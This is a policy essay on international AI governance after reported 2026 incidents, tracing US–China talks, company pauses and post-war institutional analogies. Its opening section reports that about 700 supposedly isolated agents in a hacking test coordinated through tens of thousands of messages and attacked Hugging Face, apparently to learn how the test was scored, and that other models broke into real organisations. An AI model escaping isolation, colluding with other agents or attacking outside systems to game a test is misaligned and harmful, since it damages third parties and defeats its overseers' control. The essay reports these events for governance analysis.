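The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

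On 30 July Anthropic, another leading American developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

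In March, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* listed three forms an AI crisis might take: frozen financial markets, autonomous weapons crossing a "red line", and a failure showing that people had less control over a model than they assumed. The July attack was a failure of control, but the damage companies have disclosed was small, far less than WannaCry caused.

Whether the incidents amounted to a crisis depends on who was making the decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their most important work, so their managers evidently thought they had to act at once. But President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

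### What was already under way

Some of what happened after July would have happened without the attack. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments could discuss it. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for July 2026. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* doubts that the UN can override states on technology, or that it is fast and technically capable enough to keep up.

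The European Commission gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. The EU's AI Act had set that date in 2024. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

Before the incidents, international interest in AI safety had been weakening. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, several governments set up AI safety institutes. Within two years, Chesterman writes, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Participation was also very uneven. He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined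 none.

#### The US–China dialogue

The dialogue between the United States and China also began before the July attack. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to it in Beijing in May, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) attributed their interest to concern about misuse of increasingly powerful systems.

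The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had argued for talks just before that summit. It noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models to match them soon. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already warned of large-scale attacks on American banks. The models' capabilities had therefore put AI on the leaders' agenda before any of the incidents became public.

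The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed the subject in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

The incidents can therefore explain at most what governments added after May. In the US–China talks, the main addition was a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the two leaders agreed on in Washington on 25 September. Both countries had reason to want one after the summer. No published document shows that the attacks led to the agreement, but they probably contributed, given its timing and subject.

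### Responses since July

Companies responded first. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that it said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

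In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Six days later, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors.

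| Response | Date in 2026 | Parties | Binding force | Staff or budget | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training and testing | August and September | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | None; each company decides when to resume | No new body | The companies' own reports |
| Amodei's proposals | 12 September | Anthropic; OpenAI on outside evaluators | Voluntary pledges | No new body | Outside evaluators inside each company |
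| Security Council briefing | 23 September | Council members; heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | None | No new body | None |
| US–China incident channel | 25 September | The two governments | Political commitment | Nobody publicly named to run it | None announced |
| White House accord | 29 September | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary | An official to oversee it | Outside auditors |
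| Understanding on military AI | 19 November | Trump and Xi | Political commitment | No new body | None announced |

Only the company pledges and the White House accord provide for outside checks, and they cover only American companies. None of the six responses is an international institution yet, though the incident channel is the closest to one.

The pauses are a partial exception to Wagman's argument that nobody has a reason to hold back alone. OpenAI and Anthropic paused, at some disadvantage to themselves, without any agreement with each other or with Chinese developers. But their own models had just caused harm, and each could resume when it liked. The pauses show that a company will stop briefly to fix its own systems, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a longer limit while its rivals carried on.

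### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

The two governments described the September agreement in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and the main difference is that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that a further round of the dialogue was due by the end of November.

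Neither statement defined an incident. An investor interviewed by AFP asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Bessent said in November that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 memorandum on the Moscow–Washington hotline, by contrast, specified the cable's route and who would pay for it.

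A channel would help if AI agents from one country broke into sensitive infrastructure in the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that it is unclear how either government could then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. But the channel would depend on how quickly developers detect such incidents and report them, because a government cannot warn a rival about something its own companies have not noticed. In the July attack, OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

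#### The November summit

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had gone further in October, calling for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that would apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

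Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to Reuters (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The second version could allow AI to act alone in smaller operations, and nobody has said which operations count as major.

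It is also unclear how either side would verify the other's compliance. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. Outside observers can detect an atmospheric nuclear test from another continent, but they cannot tell whether an officer or a computer program ordered a strike. The understanding also extends one from November 2024, long before an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

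Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal safeguards would be good. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In Shenzhen the two leaders and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also adopted a joint declaration, which the Romanian report says covered strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the UN.

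Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the further round of the dialogue, a separate meeting, for 27 November, again as part of their trade talks. It is not yet clear whether they met. None of the announcements from September or November includes negotiations on a binding agreement.

### Were the incidents too small?

The response may have been modest because the incidents did too little damage. They did not disrupt hospitals or banks on the scale of earlier crises, so leaders who were unsure about AI rules in June had no strong reason to change their minds in August. This explanation fits Trump's reluctance in September.

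But the size of an incident has so far been a poor guide to the international response. WannaCry led to no international agreement, whereas the AI incidents did less damage and were followed by a new channel between the two leading AI powers. Governments were also slow to agree on new rules after COVID-19, a far larger disaster. The experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that what an incident reveals can matter as much as the harm it does. The July attack showed that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents could work together, but not how much restraint would prevent something worse, so it gave governments no obvious limit to agree on.

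### Is the response still forming?

It may be too early to expect more. The two governments agreed on an incident channel ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The American and Soviet governments signed the hotline memorandum almost eight months after the Cuban missile crisis ended. On the same timetable, details of the AI channel would be due in about March 2027. The most demanding agreements usually took far longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, came more than eight years after Chernobyl.

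Trump has also shifted somewhat, from reluctance in September to support for minimal safeguards in November. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported that he said both he and Xi want regulation.

Chernobyl, one of the fastest cases, is a less encouraging comparison. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the accident, but they had IAEA guidelines to work from. Negotiators on AI have no agreed text to start with.

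The United States and China have also moved faster on trade than on AI. The same series of summits produced a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board's work includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and it already had a working group on agriculture that was due to meet soon. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit's business meetings, told the newspaper that farm trade was more straightforward than AI and chip controls. A general inability to set up joint bodies is therefore unlikely to explain the two governments' slower progress on AI.

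### Does rivalry block it?

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the US side of the AI dialogue, so his department is working with China to reduce the risks of AI while trying to slow China's progress in the technology. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that the summit would not change the American decision to engage in strategic competition. China had threatened countermeasures earlier that week.

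*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argues that competition makes binding agreements difficult. The United States has no incentive to restrict its industry through a treaty when it could do so at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or training methods. If this is right, the two governments can agree to warn each other of accidents, which helps both and requires little of either, but they cannot agree to slow down or admit inspectors. This matches what they have agreed so far, as well as the earlier cases, in which agreements mostly failed where states had much to gain by acting alone.

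In the war of attrition model, rapid progress in AI could also delay agreement by raising the value of favourable terms, even as a string of incidents makes going without an agreement more harmful. Suppose the annual harm from delay (c) doubles from 1 to 2 while the stakes (S) triple from 10 to 30. The expected delay, S/(2c), then rises from 5 years to 7.5. These invented numbers illustrate how more frequent incidents could coincide with slower agreement.

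Rivals can still cooperate, as the hotline and test ban of 1963 show. Bessent argues that keeping a human involved in major operations has nothing to do with competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. In 1946 similar confidence worked against the Baruch Plan, which demanded much more than talks. A government that is ahead may be willing to talk but reluctant to give anything up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

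Rivalry best explains why the agreements between the two governments contain no limits on development and no inspections. It explains less well why there are still no public details about the channel, since both sides would benefit from a working one. The simplest explanation for the missing details is that the governments have had only two months.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

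The incident channel offers the earliest evidence of whether the international response is still forming. If officials name the people who run the channel, define an incident and exchange a test message by the middle of 2027, the response was still forming. If a year passes without any of these steps, and no public dispute explains the delay, lack of interest becomes a more plausible explanation, which would be consistent with the incidents having been too small.

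A larger incident would test more directly whether the first ones were too small to prompt a stronger response. If AI agents shut down part of a power grid and the United States and China then began the talks on limits or inspections that they had avoided in 2026, that would support this explanation. If they only expanded the warning channel, rivalry would be the better explanation. Other countries' responses would also help, because countries such as Australia are not competing with the two to build the most capable models. If size matters most, those whose systems AI agents have entered should press harder for binding rules than similar countries that have not had this happen.

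Trade disputes may soon test the AI dialogue again, because it takes place within the trade talks and the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and the AI meetings stop while the risk from AI agents is unchanged, the dialogue depended more on the wider relationship than on the incidents. If the meetings continue through a new dispute over chips or tariffs, rivalry is less of an obstacle than it now appears. The next occasion to watch is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

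## How far the post-war cases apply to advanced AI

The incidents of 2026 have so far led to a warning channel and some voluntary pledges. People who expect a larger AI crisis to achieve more often point to what governments built after the Second World War. Their argument has four steps:

1. Between 1944 and 1948, governments agreed on lasting institutions that they could not have agreed on before.
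2. The depression and the war made this possible by changing particular conditions, such as which states were powerful and what officials believed.
3. A severe AI crisis would take place under similar conditions, or would create them.
4. A severe AI crisis would therefore make lasting international institutions possible.

The first premise is mostly true, although the ITO failed after the same war. The founding records support the second premise well for the IMF and the World Bank, but less well for the Universal Declaration. The third is the most doubtful. For the argument to work, AI has to resemble money and trade in whatever made agreement possible, though not in other respects.

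### The conditions in 1944–1948 and in 2026

| Condition | 1944–1948 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | One leading economy, which was also the main creditor | Two leading AI powers; a few companies make the essential chips |
| Planning beforehand | Official British and American drafts from 1941 | Many academic proposals; no text agreed between the two leading powers |
| Shared diagnosis | Broad agreement among treasuries on what had gone wrong | Little agreement on which risks matter or how large they are |
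| State control of what is governed | Governments set tariffs and, by then, exchange rates | Companies decide what to build and release; states control chips, markets and territory |
| Verification | Easy for tariffs and exchange rates | Feasible for large groups of chips; hard for software |
| Time available | Years, on subjects that changed slowly | The length of task that AI can complete doubles every few months |

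#### Power

The United States produced 27 per cent of world output in 1950, according to Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which adjust for differences in prices. Its share in 1945 was probably higher, since American output fell after the war while other countries recovered, but the figure of half often given in popular accounts is probably an exaggeration. On a similar basis, the IMF put the American share at about 15 per cent in 2025 and China's at almost 20 per cent. At market exchange rates the United States was still ahead, with about 26 per cent to China's 17.

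A country's share of world output is only a rough guide to its power over AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the civil goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

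Chips could give the United States some of the leverage that dollars gave it in 1944, when Britain accepted American terms because it needed a loan. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Most governments would have a reason to join, but China would have less reason because the United States already denies it the best chips and tightened the restrictions in November. To win China's consent this way, the United States would have to offer to sell it those chips.

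#### Planning and diagnosis

Proposals for international AI institutions have been around longer than Keynes's and White's plans had when the Bretton Woods conference opened. Keynes had written his first draft less than three years earlier. OpenAI's founders called for an international AI agency in the spring of 2023, more than three years ago, and scholars had made similar proposals before them. But Keynes and White were officials who later negotiated their own plans, whereas most AI proposals come from academics and companies. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed the subject at a UN summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

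Governments also disagree about what the problem with AI is, whereas by 1944 British and American officials largely agreed on what had gone wrong between the wars. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* finds that governments disagree even about what counts as credible evidence on AI, partly because companies carry out most of the technical tests. Many poorer countries worry less about the dangers of AI than about getting access to it.

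States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014, and a group of government experts has met annually since 2017. The states still disagree about what a "lethal autonomous weapon system" is and what "meaningful human control" requires. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy these weapons have generally been the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

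Several works in Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy overstate how united governments were after Hiroshima when they contrast that response with this disagreement. Governments agreed in 1946 that atomic weapons were terrible, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed completely about what to do. Governments might similarly share a fear of AI but be far from agreeing on what the problem is.

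#### Verification

Governments in the 1940s could usually tell whether others were keeping their promises, because traders could look up a tariff or watch an exchange rate. With AI, inspectors cannot easily tell what a piece of software can do, and its owner can copy or alter it in minutes. Scholars who think verification is possible therefore concentrate on chips. Hatz cites Baker's argument that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than checking past nuclear agreements, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

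Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends coded questions to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing, which would help to protect trade secrets. If a company secretly uses a share p of its registered chips, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p is 10 per cent, the chance that 30 checks all miss is about 4 per cent.

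Finding undeclared chips is much harder because, unlike uranium, they give off no detectable radiation. Once somebody steals or publishes a model's weights, others can run it without repeating the training, which has no close parallel with nuclear materials. Belfield also assumes that the most capable systems will keep needing vast data centres, but acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the plan.

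#### Time

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are about four months. The table shows how much the length would grow in the time governments took to get from a first draft to a result in the post-war cases.

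| Institution | From draft to result | Months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | September 1941 to March 1947 | 66 | 93,000-fold | 690-fold |
| World Bank | December 1941 to June 1946 | 54 | 12,000-fold | 210-fold |
| GATT | December 1945 to January 1948 | 25 | 76-fold | 12-fold |
| Universal Declaration | June 1947 to December 1948 | 18 | 23-fold | 6-fold |

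The larger figures are not forecasts, because METR considers its own measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours and nobody knows whether the trend will continue for five years. But even the slower rate and the shortest negotiation imply a sixfold change, so by the time negotiators agreed on rules, the systems would be quite unlike those that existed when talks began.

The FATF worked faster. The Group of Seven large economies created it by declaration in July 1989, and it published its first forty recommendations nine months later, in April 1990. That is long enough for a fivefold change at the faster rate. The FATF could move quickly because its recommendations were not a treaty and it started with only 16 members.

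### A catastrophe too large to learn from

All of this assumes that governments survive the crisis and can act on what it taught them. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, distinguishes ordinary shared problems, such as overfishing, from rare global catastrophes. Societies can learn to manage a fishery by seeing other fisheries collapse. They get no such practice with an event that has never happened and might happen only once. Wiener names three causes of neglect:

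- People overlook dangers of which they can recall no example, which he calls the unavailability heuristic.
- They do not become more concerned in proportion as the number of possible victims grows, which he calls mass numbing.
- The threat of punishment deters too little, because a large enough disaster may leave nobody able to impose it.

He concludes that the best argument for acting in advance is that people cannot learn from such a disaster, rather than that they are uncertain about it. He also warns that precautions can create serious risks of their own.

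A small calculation shows what this means for waiting. Suppose that each major AI incident has a probability q of being so destructive that no recovery is possible. If the world does recover, governments build an effective institution with probability p, and otherwise they wait for the next incident. The chance that the unrecoverable disaster comes before the institution is:

q / (q + (1 − q) × p)

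If q is 5 per cent and p is 25 per cent, the chance is about 17 per cent. It falls to about 10 per cent if p is 50 per cent. Even if governments always learned from the first incident they survived, the chance would be 5 per cent. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but whatever they are, better preparation reduces the danger of waiting without ever bringing it below q.

The usual reply is that a much smaller incident may be enough. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* suggests that narrow, technical crises in sectors such as finance and health may be easier to act on than general disruption, because experts in those fields already have some authority. Its main evidence is WannaCry, which changed national policy but produced no international agreement. Chernobyl is a better example because it led to treaties, although the first ones covered only warnings and assistance.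 Narrow incidents may well lead to institutions with limited remits, which would help most if later dangers resembled the earlier ones.

### An incident that makes leadership more valuable

A disaster can also show governments how powerful AI has become. Stalin responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build a bomb. Both the United States and China hope that AI will give them an advantage no rival could match, so each sees losing the race as a threat to its survival. A disaster makes delay more harmful, which pushes governments to agree sooner, but in the war of attrition model the higher stakes can cancel out that effect.

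The effect of an incident probably depends on what it reveals. If an AI system escapes from its developer, governments learn that the winner of the race might be unable to control its AI, which makes winning less attractive. If a state uses AI to shut down a rival's power grid, governments learn that the technology works as a weapon. The July attack on Hugging Face was evidence of both, because the agents were effective hackers and nobody had told them to attack the company.

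Nuclear rivals did reach agreements once each could destroy the other. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, think mutual vulnerability could arise sooner. In their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, which would deter both from seeking dominance alone.

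Such a balance might make negotiation easier, but it depends on each government detecting the other's project in time, which is again the problem of verification. It could also be dangerous while it lasted. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors pose particular risks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after superpower parity but also after the Cuban missile crisis.

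### Private companies

Governments in the 1940s were negotiating over their own policies. Chesterman's main objection to current thinking about AI institutions is that private companies now decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. He illustrates this with the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which states commit to making their laws on digital technology consistent with international human rights law but only "call on" companies to respect human rights.

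The largest technology companies have far more to spend than AI regulators do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* contrasts a forecast of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU allocated to implement and enforce its AI Act. By the spring, four companies alone planned to spend about $725 billion, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. By comparison, Britain had given its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Regulators mostly cannot afford to test the most advanced models independently, so they rely on what developers choose to tell them.

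Private bankers had great influence over money until the depression destroyed much of their power. AI companies have suffered nothing similar. They are growing, and much of the economy depends on their success, so a government that restrains them risks causing a slump. A crisis that discredited the companies might weaken their influence over AI, as the depression weakened the bankers' influence over money, but the incidents of 2026 did not come close to doing so.

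States still have power over AI development, and Chesterman does not claim otherwise. The United States controls exports of advanced chips. In January 2025 it also restricted exports of the weights of some models, under a rule that the next administration declined to enforce and moved to rescind. More recently it has provided for government checks on new models before release, but the checks are voluntary and the tests are secret. States also control the land and electricity that data centres need, and can shut a company out of their markets. But they have lacked a settled intention to use these powers for safety.

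Some of the companies now ask for common limits. In November, UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI wanted developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued from its own experience that pausing alone is costly, and that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind. Export industries supported the IMF in 1945 for a similar mixture of public and private reasons. But Chesterman notes that technology companies tend to accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals, and nobody has yet tested OpenAI's offer with a law.

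### Rules made in haste

A crisis leaves little time to ask who will bear the burden of new rules or whether anyone understands the problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, countries outside the main forums had rules imposed on them. More countries could be in that position with AI, since most take little part in the talks about it. Rules written by a few governments could also favour those governments permanently, as the IMF's voting rules have.

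Lawmakers acting in haste can also write a mistaken idea into law. Chesterman gives the example of the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be imprisoned for sharing a password with their spouse. Waiting also has a drawback, which the scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time they are clear. When a crisis comes late and governments have only weeks to respond, they face the disadvantages of both haste and waiting.

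Governments can reduce this danger by including an end date, a scheduled review or an easy way to amend the rules. On Fearon's theory, such provisions would also speed up agreement. Wide participation helps with fairness but can slow agreement.

### An IAEA for AI

Three of OpenAI's founders said in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that within a year the search for a single institution had faded, because the problems and the parties were too varied.

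Belfield's plan is among the more detailed. His International AI Agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI while also setting safeguards and checking compliance with them. It would grow in stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes cooperate more closely in an international network.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at their regular AI summits.
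4. The agency starts to monitor whether countries apply the safeguards.
5. Inspectors carry out trial audits of data centres.

The first stage has begun. The third looked more plausible when Belfield wrote in 2024, before the summits turned from safety to promoting AI.

Critics in Hatz's review object that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, that AI software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that AI may change faster than an agency can respond. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that such an agency was unlikely because states would struggle to control the spread of the technology.

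The disagreement arises partly because the IAEA had much weaker inspection powers in 1957 than it later gained under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could probably found an AI agency with similarly weak powers soon, since it would require little of them. An agency with the stronger powers would need a bargain in which most countries gave up something valuable, and the United States and China might have to accept the kind of inspections that the nuclear powers largely avoided. People who support "an IAEA for AI" often seem to want the stronger powers but expect governments to agree to them as easily as they would to the weaker ones.

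Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed a different model in Foreign Affairs in December: an organisation that would set standards and leave enforcement to governments. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. *„Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay, says that the organisation would certify countries whose laws met its standards and encourage them to trade AI technology only with one another. The standards would include safety assessments by outside experts and strict supervision of AI systems that improve themselves. Trager thinks governments could set up the organisation within months by a declaration at a summit, as they did with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

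This avoids the hardest problem of verification, because no foreign inspector would enter a company. But the FATF gets its power from banks, which avoid countries on its lists for fear of losing access to the main financial centres. The threat of losing access could also work on a country that needs American chips or models, but it is hard to see who could use it against the United States or China, which would have the most dangerous systems. Trager's organisation would therefore be more useful for limiting the spread of risky AI than for slowing the leading countries.

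### What the nuclear analogy can show

Hatz examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that most authors are not looking for an institution to copy, so critics who list the differences between bombs and software miss the point. These authors use nuclear history in three other ways. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence. They learn what to avoid. Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that secrecy would not give a leading AI developer much extra time for safety work. They also use it to make ambitious ideas respectable, since governments once seriously discussed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international ownership.

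Hatz's defence is convincing up to a point. A difference can be as informative as a similarity if we know why the original policy worked. But the review cannot show that the lessons are correct. It includes only works that draw recommendations for AI from nuclear history, which excludes authors who studied the comparison and found nothing useful. Hatz also notes that history cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and that which episode is most relevant may change faster than scholars can study it. Earlier works concentrated on the 1940s, while more recent ones often draw on the IAEA and later treaties.

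The post-war economic institutions are poor models for an AI agency, because the IMF governed something that states already controlled. They are more useful as a guide to where to look for obstacles. The ITO, for example, failed because it had to satisfy both foreign governments and Congress.

### Three strategies

#### Build now

Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence immediately. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue more generally that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

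Acting now is the only one of the three strategies that does not depend on surviving a disaster first. The Montreal Protocol and the telegraph union are encouraging precedents, but in both cases states had little to gain by acting alone. A ban on superintelligence would be more like the Baruch Plan, which required the leading power to give up its advantage and its rival to trust the inspectors. Trager's standards body would require much less of states and therefore has a better chance. Even if a ban fails, the attempt may make a smaller agreement easier to reach, as the plan for an ITO helped to produce the GATT.

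#### Prepare for a crisis

Chatham House expects governments to stay deadlocked until a crisis, and recommends preparing what they will need when it comes. Its main recommendations are:

- Draft treaties in advance, with a fixed core and optional parts that governments can match to the crisis.
- Agree on "red lines" that would set off particular responses, such as reporting a threat.
- Give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and let them host international teams of experts.
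- Create emergency powers that take effect only under defined conditions and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny.
- Build ways to interrupt or shut down AI systems, and hold exercises so that officials have practised using them.
- Set up private channels between governments, and methods for jointly establishing who or what caused an incident.

The post-war cases support the first of these, because a plan was ready in every successful founding. Chatham House's own example, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, is less apt because no disaster was involved. The amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs. Governments had a draft years earlier and adopted it once their positions had moved closer together, so the example shows that a draft can be useful whenever the politics change.

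Drafting an agreement in advance also has limits, as Chatham House partly concedes. It says that states should settle the key obligations in the first draft but leave difficult questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty for later. Negotiations usually fail on those questions. The Pandemic Agreement also put off its hardest question, and no state can yet sign it. A draft that the United States and China had not helped to write would be even less useful. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, for example, was unusually thorough but did not persuade the Soviet Union.

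#### Rely on overlapping smaller bodies

Matthijs Maas, in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), describes AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. He favours neither a single organisation nor a fixed blueprint. In Chesterman's summary, Maas thinks a regime complex lets governments experiment and learn from one another. Maas is sceptical of banning particular AI techniques, which often have both harmless and harmful uses, and prefers to focus on what systems can do.

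The Carnegie Endowment gives practical reasons for the same view. Different tasks need different members. Assessing the science might involve every country, while rules on military uses may work only among a few. Some bodies could admit companies, and many could start without a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and "forum shopping", in which a government chooses whichever body suits it. The Carnegie Endowment regards cyberspace as a warning of how serious these problems can become when the major powers disagree.

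The post-war settlement was itself a regime complex and benefited from it. Because trade, money and human rights were negotiated separately, the failure of the ITO did not bring down the IMF. But the IMF and the GATT each covered the main powers in their fields, whereas a collection of AI bodies could include dozens of countries and still leave out the decisions that matter most. Chesterman criticises Maas for often writing about what "we" should do without explaining why states and companies would do it. He adds that new norms take time to spread through small groups, and that there may not be enough time.

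Governments can combine the three strategies to some extent. A standards body founded now could draft the emergency texts and become one part of a regime complex. The strategies conflict mainly because they need the attention of the same few officials and experts, and because they imply different levels of urgency to governments.

### Does planning for a crisis make one more likely?

A government that has already drafted a treaty for use after a disaster may feel less need to prevent the disaster. Its experts may spend their time on exercises instead of safeguards. Opponents of regulation could also use the plan as an argument for waiting. Chatham House says that it does not regard crises as desirable, but the objection is that planning for them could have these effects whatever the planners' motives.

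The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much complacency it would take to make preparation harmful. With q at 5 per cent, preparation that raises p from 25 to 50 per cent reduces the chance of an unrecoverable disaster from 17 to 10 per cent. If governments' complacency also raised q to 10 per cent, the chance would be 18 per cent, slightly worse than with no preparation. In this example, preparation does harm only if it nearly doubles the probability that an incident is unrecoverable. The calculation leaves out how often incidents happen, which complacency could also increase.

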